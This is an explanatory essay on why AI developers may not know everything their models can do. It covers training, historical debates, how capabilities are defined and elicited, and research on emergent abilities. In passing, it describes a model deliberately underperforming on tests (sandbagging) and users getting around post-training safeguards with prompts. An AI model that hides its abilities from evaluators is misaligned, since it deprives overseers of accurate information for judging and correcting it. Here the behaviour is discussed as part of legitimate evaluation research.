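# Unforeseen capabilities in AI systems, and why their makers may not know of them

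## How AI systems come to have abilities nobody wrote

An unforeseen capability is something an AI system can do that its makers did not deliberately build in and did not know about when they built it. Sometimes they still do not know about it when they release the system. The subject comes up mainly with large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their abilities come from training rather than from instructions written by engineers. Engineers train a model on an enormous quantity of text and then test it, which reveals some of its abilities.

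In ordinary software, by contrast, programmers write a procedure for each ability. To make a calculator add, a programmer writes a procedure that lines up the digits, starts at the right, and carries the one. Anyone who reads the code can point to the lines that do this. If nobody writes a procedure for square roots, the calculator can't compute them. Such programs can still surprise their programmers, through bugs or features that combine oddly, but the programmers can trace what happened in the code.

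A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text, and the code that applies them. That code has no lines for adding, and it is the same whether the model can add or not. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that "nobody writes these systems line by line." Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Redwood Research, told them that developers have much less scope to design specific behaviours than in traditional software: "you're sort of growing it." OpenAI's chief scientist gives a similar account. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness what comes out of one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. This process is simpler and less interpretable than the collection of techniques for specific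 capabilities that modern AI might look like from afar.

### What the makers choose and what they find out

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a model, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes its steps. The makers start with a network whose weights are random. They feed it text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty based on the probability given to the token that really came next, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more likely. It repeats this many times with more text.

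The penalty is the loss. For a single token it is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half pays 1 bit; at one in a hundred it pays about 6.6 bits. The loss over a whole text of T tokens is the average:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

The loss is also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. To find out how well a model predicts text in general, not just text it has absorbed, its makers measure the loss on material they kept out of training. How low the loss gets depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (Du, 2024).

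Addition is one example. The training text contains some sums, in textbooks, receipts and forum posts. When the model reaches "17 + 25 =", it lowers its loss by giving "42" a high probability. One way to do this is to memorise common sums, which works up to a point because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and most of them will appear nowhere in the text. Weights that carry out something like real addition predict those sums as well, so training may produce such weights. It may instead produce weights that get the first and last digits right but make mistakes in the middle, and nobody decides which of these happens.

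The makers would not see this happen by watching the loss, either. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum. A model that goes from giving each correct answer a one-in-a-hundred chance to getting them all right lowers its average loss by less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token. The makers choose the network's design, the text, the loss function, the compute and when to stop, and they can follow the average loss closely, but they have to find out separately whether the model can add. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses OpenAI has published for 13 of its models. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels of loss (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

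A pretrained model, or base model, continues whatever text it is given. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. AI Futures' best guess in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that OpenAI began training its base models to reason around 2023 or 2024, using a combination of two methods. One is fine-tuning, which is more training of the same predictive kind on a smaller set of high-quality examples. The other is reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the program grades them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

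At this stage, the makers choose the examples, the problems and the grader. For a word problem whose answer is 42, the grader may check only for the 42. If the model reaches that answer more often when it first writes out the arithmetic step by step, training will strengthen that habit, but it will equally strengthen any trick that happens to produce right answers. The makers learn afterwards which the model picked up. They may also learn that the model had gained abilities in pretraining that they had not managed to use. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls RLSlow, a mid-2023 research project whose first results persuaded the team that they could train models to reason on a larger scale. Pachocki and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in what they had found. Pachocki describes the training as "unlocking" pretrained models' ability to produce their own chains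 of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

Then the makers evaluate the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows comparisons between models. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, the makers give the model a task and watch what it does, much as one would test a person. If they set a thousand three-digit sums and the model gets 980 right, they have good evidence that it can add three-digit numbers laid out in that way, but they still do not know whether it can add in binary, add up hours and minutes, or spot the one invoice in a stack whose total someone has altered. The makers might in principle learn more by examining the weights directly, and VandeHei and Allen report that every frontier lab now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing,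 partly by studying the wiring inside it. They also report that the companies do not know what their models are truly capable of when working autonomously alongside other AI agents.

Release is the last step. The makers decide who may use the model, which tools it can reach (a spreadsheet, a web browser, a program that runs code) and which requests to block. Users then try far more things than the testers did. Someone may connect the model to a company's accounts and find that it is good or bad at a job nobody had thought to test. This can happen even if the model's weights have not changed since training ended.

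Pachocki's essay also describes AI as grown rather than designed and, according to Wallstreetcn's *RSI真的来了*, calls large training runs experiments whose results often astonish the people who run them. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), whose title says roughly that Silicon Valley's talk of putting the brakes on AI should not frighten China, objects that the word "grown" shifts responsibility away from the companies. It argues that people control the loss function, the data, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the switch that stops the run, and that being unable to interpret a system does not make it uncontrollable. This is right as far as it goes, and the metaphor should not excuse anybody. But everything on that list is an input. A company can control all of them, and stop the training whenever it likes, without knowing what the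 resulting model can do, even whether it can add five-digit numbers.

### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, people were already arguing about whether a machine can do more than its maker knows. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In the last of them, Note G (reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace*, 2012), she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. The Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." This was a fair description of the Engine. In the notes' worked examples, punched cards fix each multiplication and division and their order, so whoever prepares the cards already knows the method.

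The British mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's remark a century later. Turing (1950) accepted that the evidence available to her gave no reason to believe that machines could originate anything, but he denied that machines can therefore never surprise us. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, and he attributed this largely to his own hurried calculations. He thought the opposite view rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what the rules lead to.

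The programs discussed so far are ordinary ones, and a critic could say that a more careful programmer would not have been surprised by them. But Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In normal computing, by contrast, he said the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He suggested that learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and that there are probably a great many ways to do so. The addition example fits this description, since memorised sums and real addition both satisfy a grader who asks only common sums. Turing also noted that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, their number limits how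 much information the pupil can receive, and a mark for a right answer conveys very little about how to reach one.

Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. Trained models are much more regular than this extreme case, and one that gets 500 two-digit sums right will very probably get the next one right. But Turing's program shows that even long testing may not reveal what a system will do with an input unlike those already tried.

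Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and may therefore be both effective and dangerous. His evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each with a numerical weight. From time to time it worked out which weights would best have separated the games won from the games lost, then played on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, although they remained clumsy in the endgame.

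Wiener worried about machines' speed as much as their intelligence. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but a machine works fast and may finish its task before they understand it well enough to step in. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient falls. Similarly, people may be able to switch a machine off but lack the information they need to know that they should.

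Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* in September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules, and it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in the draft of a review, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's late concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears largely unjustified.

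Much of this quarrel is about will and intention. Samuel could be right about both without settling the question of abilities, since a program needs no will of its own to beat its author at checkers. His claim that nothing comes out of a program that nobody put in does concern abilities. It is true of the causes, because the makers of both the checkers program and a language model supplied the procedure and the data, and the text already contained the sums. But it doesn't follow that the makers knew what the program would do, for the reason Turing had given ten years earlier. Samuel lost to his program because, although he could have stated every rule in it, he did not know which move it would play.

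The checkers case is also milder than that of language models. Samuel had picked the game and written the list of factors by hand, so he could be surprised only by how well the program played and which moves it made. The makers of a language model write no list of factors and pick no single task, so they can be wrong about which abilities the model has as well as how strong they are.

The claim to examine is that the makers of an AI system may not know everything it can do, even after they have tested and released it. This ignorance can be dangerous even when people still direct or approve much of what the system does.

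## What it means for a system to have a capability, and for its makers to know it

One sum, such as "What is 23 + 34?", is not enough to test whether a model can add. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin explain the problems with this kind of test in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A model might answer correctly by luck. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of answering any question correctly, but nobody would conclude that it can add. A model that can add might also fail because of the way someone worded the question.

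Psychologists deal with misleading failures by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines should do the same. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and may drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

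Some failures are still good evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To rule this out, researchers had a chimpanzee named Nim grow up in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

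One could therefore say that a model can add if there are some conditions under which it reliably gets sums right. Harding and Sharadin think that this is roughly what people in machine learning have in mind. Their objection is a prompt that reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model gives the right answer, but only by repeating a number. Their own definition adds a condition. Put simply:

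A model can do X if, under some conditions, it would reliably succeed at X if it tried.

The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the rule that software uses to pick each token from the model's probabilities, and any tools connected to the model. The model is just the network and its weights.

### What "trying" means for a model

In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model is trying to add when adding is the best explanation of its output. The word "try" does not imply that the model has a will or intentions, which Samuel denied to machines. They propose testing for this by changing the input and observing the output. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, while rephrasing the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model that has followed an order to output 57 will still answer 57 when the numbers change. If the order was to give a random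 number between 50 and 60, the answer may change even when the sum stays the same.

A model can try to do something and fail. If its answers to addition problems are always one too low, they depend on the numbers and not on how the question is phrased, so the model is trying to add but can't.

The test also catches models that succeed in the wrong way. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, which scored well on benchmarks for judging whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave wrong answers, BERT did worse.

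To evaluate a model by this definition, testers ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the answers where it wasn't trying, and see how often the rest are right. If they discard nearly everything, they learn little. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. In translation, for instance, any change to the input may be relevant, so testers have nothing to hold constant. Testers also cannot distinguish two abilities by behaviour alone if both would always produce the same outputs, so researchers may need to look inside the model.

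A model that never tries poses a harder problem. Suppose that post-training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin's possible fix is to count a model as having an ability only if some action with a realistic chance of happening would lead to success. But people get around real post-training with prompts, and a little further training easily undoes it, so Harding and Sharadin conclude that for most abilities it changes how often a model tries and leaves the ability in place.

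### Capability, behaviour, propensity and power

A model's behaviour on a given occasion can fall below what it is capable of. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports an experiment on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. The researchers gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either correct or contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little. Codex had already shown that it could do better, and the researchers' explanation is that it had learned to continue text in the style of what came before. They thought confusion caused by the bugs was unlikely to matter much, because the model's training data was full of bad code.

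A propensity is a tendency, such as the tendency to match bad code with bad code. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. More capability never hurts, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. One of their examples is a model that can compare amounts of money but prefers red things to blue things, and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. The researchers tested six families of models on deliberately easy questions, so that wrong answers would reflect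 propensities instead of a lack of ability. They predicted the models' success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

What an AI system can do also depends on what surrounds the model. If a company puts a perfect filter between a model and its users, the model keeps a harmful ability but the deployed system lacks it. Conversely, Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that cannot create it by itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (a model's set-up and surroundings) separately. Carrying out cyberattacks is a capability, a tendency to make things up is a propensity, and access to tools and the number of users are affordances. Autonomy appears twice, because being able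 to work without supervision is a capability, while the amount of supervision people actually give is an affordance.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success is

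1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 100 attempts it is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is about 95%. An ability that hardly ever shows up in a single attempt can become fairly dependable for someone who can repeat the attempt many times and recognise a right answer. Repetition is therefore useful in programming, where running tests can show which program works. It is less useful for medical advice, where a patient would have no way to find the good suggestion among a thousand.

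The formula also assumes that p is the chance of success on this particular problem, not an average over many problems. A model that always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the other 999 has an average success rate of one in a thousand, but repeated attempts won't help it solve any more of them.

Testers can easily miss such an ability. In 100 attempts they would see no success about 90% of the time. They would then estimate p as zero, and the formula would give zero for any number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that putting a measured success rate into the formula gives too low a result on average. The remedy there is to collect n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

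1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the chance that k answers picked from the pile include at least one correct one.

Researchers draw the line between ability and luck in different places. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets one threshold for practical impossibility and a higher one for reliable ability. A success rate of one in a thousand would usually fall in the frontier between them. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) gives models three runs at each task. It counts a task towards a model's capability ceiling if at least one run succeeds, and towards its reliability floor if all three do. A task that a model completes once in a thousand tries would count towards even the ceiling in only 0.3% of such tests. Harding and Sharadin require reliability, but add that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause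 for concern.

It seems best to include the number of attempts in the description of the ability. The model cannot reliably solve the problem in one attempt, but with 1,000 attempts and a good checker it succeeds 63% of the time. UNIFORM still doesn't count as having the ability, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its chance of producing a particular 20-token answer is about one in 10^94, and nobody will ever run enough attempts for that to matter.

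Suppose a model gets long sums right only if the prompt puts a space between every two digits. This model can add by Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires only that some suitable conditions exist. They favour comparing models using each one's best prompt, however peculiar. But the prompt has to work for many sums, because one that works only for 23 + 34 probably contains the answer in some form. A deployed product that uses the model may still be unable to add, for example if customers can only choose questions from a fixed menu and so can't put in the spaces.

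The third case is a model that succeeds only after brief further training. Harding and Sharadin regard the retrained model as strictly a new model, but they accept that its success is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability, if the further training was tiny compared with the original training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* uses a broader definition, under which a model is capable of a task if it can be trained to do it with far less data than it saw in pretraining, provided that the training draws on "capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". That condition is difficult to check. Suppose that the makers train a model on 200 sums in binary. If it then gets thousands of other binary sums right, it probably had most of what it needed already. If it gets only the same 200 right, it has memorised them. If it needed ten million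 examples, it seems more natural to say that the makers taught it. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, but for safety, how easy the training is matters more than where the boundary lies, because a dangerous ability that a user could bring out in an afternoon is a risk even if the original model strictly lacked it.

### What successes and failures show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task conclusively establishes that a system has the capability, so tests give a lower bound on what it can do. This is a little too strong, since the system might have succeeded through luck or memorisation. But a single correct 500-line program that exists nowhere in the training data is enough to show the capability, because neither explains it. It may still be unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings.

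Failures are weaker evidence because they have many possible causes. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, left out a tool or made a mistake in their software. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises testers to check whether a low score reflects a refusal to answer or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. It also warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones, and suggests treating results as valid only for a limited time.

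A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers are better at elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a model without it never passes. If their methods would reveal the ability 90% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If their methods would reveal it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. Even good elicitation cannot rule out rare successes. A model that succeeds three times in a thousand on average still has about a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

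Companies that sign the EU code on artificialintelligenceact.eu promise to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as relevant misusers could, and to do so with the tools and software they expect people to use with the model. Outsiders can find it difficult to judge whether the makers tried hard enough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, but all of them were weak at listing elicitation conditions in detail. Without such a list, a reader who learns that a model failed a test on biological weapons cannot tell whether the failure is closer to the 9% case or the 44% case.

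### What the makers may not know

Makers can know that a model has an ability without knowing how strong it is. One common way of measuring strength, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues take as their starting point, places the model's ability θ and a task's difficulty b on the same scale:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. When the model's ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. With a = 1, it succeeds about 88% of the time on a task two units easier than that and 12% of the time on one two units harder. To estimate θ well, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. If it gets every three-digit sum right, they know that it can add but not whether it could add thirty-digit numbers. The most capable models often get nearly everything right on older benchmarks, which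 then give little more than a lower bound on their ability.

Knowing when an ability will arrive is a different problem, because makers have to predict what a model they have not yet trained will be able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments may help, since what today's models can do with a lot of help may indicate what later ones will do without it. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution about projections from current limitations. Makers might correctly expect their next model to be better at finding security flaws and still be wrong about whether it will be good enough to break into a bank.

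Makers may also know of a general capability without knowing the specific things it makes possible. Harding and Sharadin observe that most abilities have no benchmark, so people infer them from performance on something more general. For example, the makers may know that a model writes good code but never consider that it could therefore write a program to forge a particular company's invoices.

An ability can escape the makers in four ways:

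- They did not forecast it. They trained a larger model expecting better prose, and it could also do long multiplication.
- They did not bring it out. They tested the model's arithmetic, but without asking it to write out its working first, and it failed.
- The model hid it. It could have done the sums but deliberately gave wrong answers during the test.
- They never tested for it, or had no way to measure it. Nobody thought to try binary, or the ability was one that no fixed test captures well, such as making new mathematical discoveries.

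Makers can be unaware of an ability for several reasons at once, and some reasons keep them unaware for longer than others. If they failed to forecast the ability, they may discover it on the first day of testing, before anyone outside the company has used the model. If they tested for it badly, were deceived by the model or never looked, they may release the model without knowing that it has the ability.

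## Abilities that appear only in larger models

An ability is hardest to forecast when smaller models show no sign of it. If scores rise steadily with model size, the makers can extend the trend to a size they have not yet trained. If every small model does no better than chance, extending the trend leads them to expect the same of a large one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which the large model did much better. They define an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and conclude that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

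### The curves that started the argument

Many reported examples of these abilities use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training. One benchmark tested addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (a model's parameters are essentially its weights), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition alone, a model with 6 billion parameters was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

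The pattern was similar on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. In three model families, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

The makers of GPT-3 misjudged why it failed at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even their largest model did no better than chance when it saw one solved example. They suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's architecture or its training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters, and the greater scale was enough for it to beat chance.

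However, the size at which an ability appears varies between models. A version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because Google used better training data. So "larger" has to mean larger than other models made in much the same way. These models are all now several generations old.

### How scoring can produce a jump

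In 2023, the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a grader might accept a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

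| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The left-hand column could describe six models that improve steadily with size. Someone who saw only the middle column would think that the first three were hopeless and that the ability appeared suddenly near the end. Small tests make this worse, because the first model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts and a test of 100 questions would usually miss the ability.

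The general version starts from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which loss falls as models grow. For a model with N parameters and an answer of m tokens:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative

p = e^(−loss per token)

whole-answer accuracy ≈ p^m

The loss falls smoothly as N increases, but on a graph the accuracy for long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula as an approximation and acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry, for instance, may get several digits wrong together.

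"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, and the scores improved smoothly with size. They also generated more questions and found that even the smallest model gave exactly right answers more often than chance.

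Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single letter and there is nothing to multiply. A model gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. Suppose a model gives the right option 33% and a wrong one 35%, and a slightly larger model gives them 35% and 33%. The mark goes from zero to one, although the probabilities have hardly changed. The Brier score avoids this by measuring how far the probabilities are from the right answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared.

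"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found apparent jumps in performance under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. This concentration is informative because BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics.

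"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes experiments that deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They produced the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

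These experiments show that the scoring method can create a jump, and did so in some well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. An article about their work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went much further, under the subheading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

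### Whether a smooth score would have warned anyone

One reply is that people need entirely correct answers. A company that uses a model to add up invoices can't use totals with nine digits out of ten correct, and a program with one wrong token may not run at all. For such users, the rise from 0.1% to 90% in fully correct answers is what matters, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes this point and adds that it is unclear whether anyone can predict the all-or-nothing score from the smooth one. Some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, also lack an obvious smooth score.

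The same work warns of hindsight bias. Researchers saw the jump first and then looked for a measure that made it disappear, which is easier than choosing the right measure beforehand. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models that scored at chance. They had also noted that requiring an exact match could hide gradual progress. But they could not tell from the falling loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

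The hindsight objection is weaker for future tests. Makers worried about a particular task can write down the correct answers today and track the probability each new model assigns to them. A rise in per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 would then be a warning, even though the model would still fail nearly every question. Makers can do this only for tasks they have thought of and whose answers they know, so a better scoring rule will not reveal an ability that nobody is measuring.

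### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some jumps in ability remain even when scored with smooth measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 benchmarks, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2 (roughly 3.2 bits per token) and then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

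For the two sets of exam questions, the researchers checked whether smoother scoring would remove the threshold. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same point as accuracy. The Brier score did improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues explain why this can mislead. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

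(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that is confidently wrong scores worse than 0.75. The early improvement only brought the models to 0.75, so they had become less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding right ones.

A threshold in loss still gives makers little warning, because they cannot locate it until some model has passed it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. The threshold also does not explain what changed in the model, although the researchers suspect that the four benchmarks behaved differently because they are harder.

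#### Skills that work only together

One possible explanation is that hard tasks require several simpler skills at once. A pupil who knows the times tables and can carry, but doesn't know how to line up the partial products, gets almost no long multiplications right. Once the pupil learns that step, they get nearly all of them right. Eric Michaud and others proposed a hypothesis of this kind, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe as very interesting. They suggest that predicting text consists of many small, separate skills, and that larger networks have room for more of them and so are more likely to have every skill a task needs.

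There is now direct evidence for something like this in small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, an open family with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the prompt contained a string of numbers ending in 9, followed by the same string without its last number, and the model had to supply the 9. In the training run they show, the probability of 9 stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies. Over the same interval, there was a change in some of the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens affect the prediction of the next one. These heads went from drawing almost evenly on all earlier tokens to a clear pattern. One came to draw on the previous token and another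 on the place to copy from, and the task needs both.

The researchers tested whether these patterns produced the ability by taking the copy from just before the jump and forcing up to 16 of its heads to use the patterns from just after it. This recovered most of the missing performance without further training. In another experiment, small models had to calculate each bit of an output from three of 16 input bits, without being told which three. Their loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever they found the right three bits for another output bit. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right bits from the start, the models learned smoothly and almost at once, so the slow part had been finding those bits.

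The forced patterns matter because a sudden rise in a continuous measure doesn't prove that much has changed in the model. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces one such rise to softmax, the calculation that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The measure rose by 0.69 in one training step, while the gap between the raw scores changed by only 0.009. Baherwani and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, because the ability appeared when they altered the heads.

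These jumps happened during the training of one model, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. But the larger Pythia models learned the patterns earlier on average and more reliably. Anyone who tested only the finished models could therefore have found an ability that all the large models had and some small ones lacked.

#### Luck in training

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order in which it receives the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models of each size to add numbers, changing only the seed. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could often add the longer numbers and one that almost never could. As size increased, the share of successful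 models rose gradually.

This can look like a jump to anyone who trains one model of each size. If the chance of success is 10%, 35%, 70% and 95% at four increasing sizes, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. The developer might then conclude that the ability requires a model of the third size, even though about a third of models of the second size would have had it. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size, since models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, although they added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

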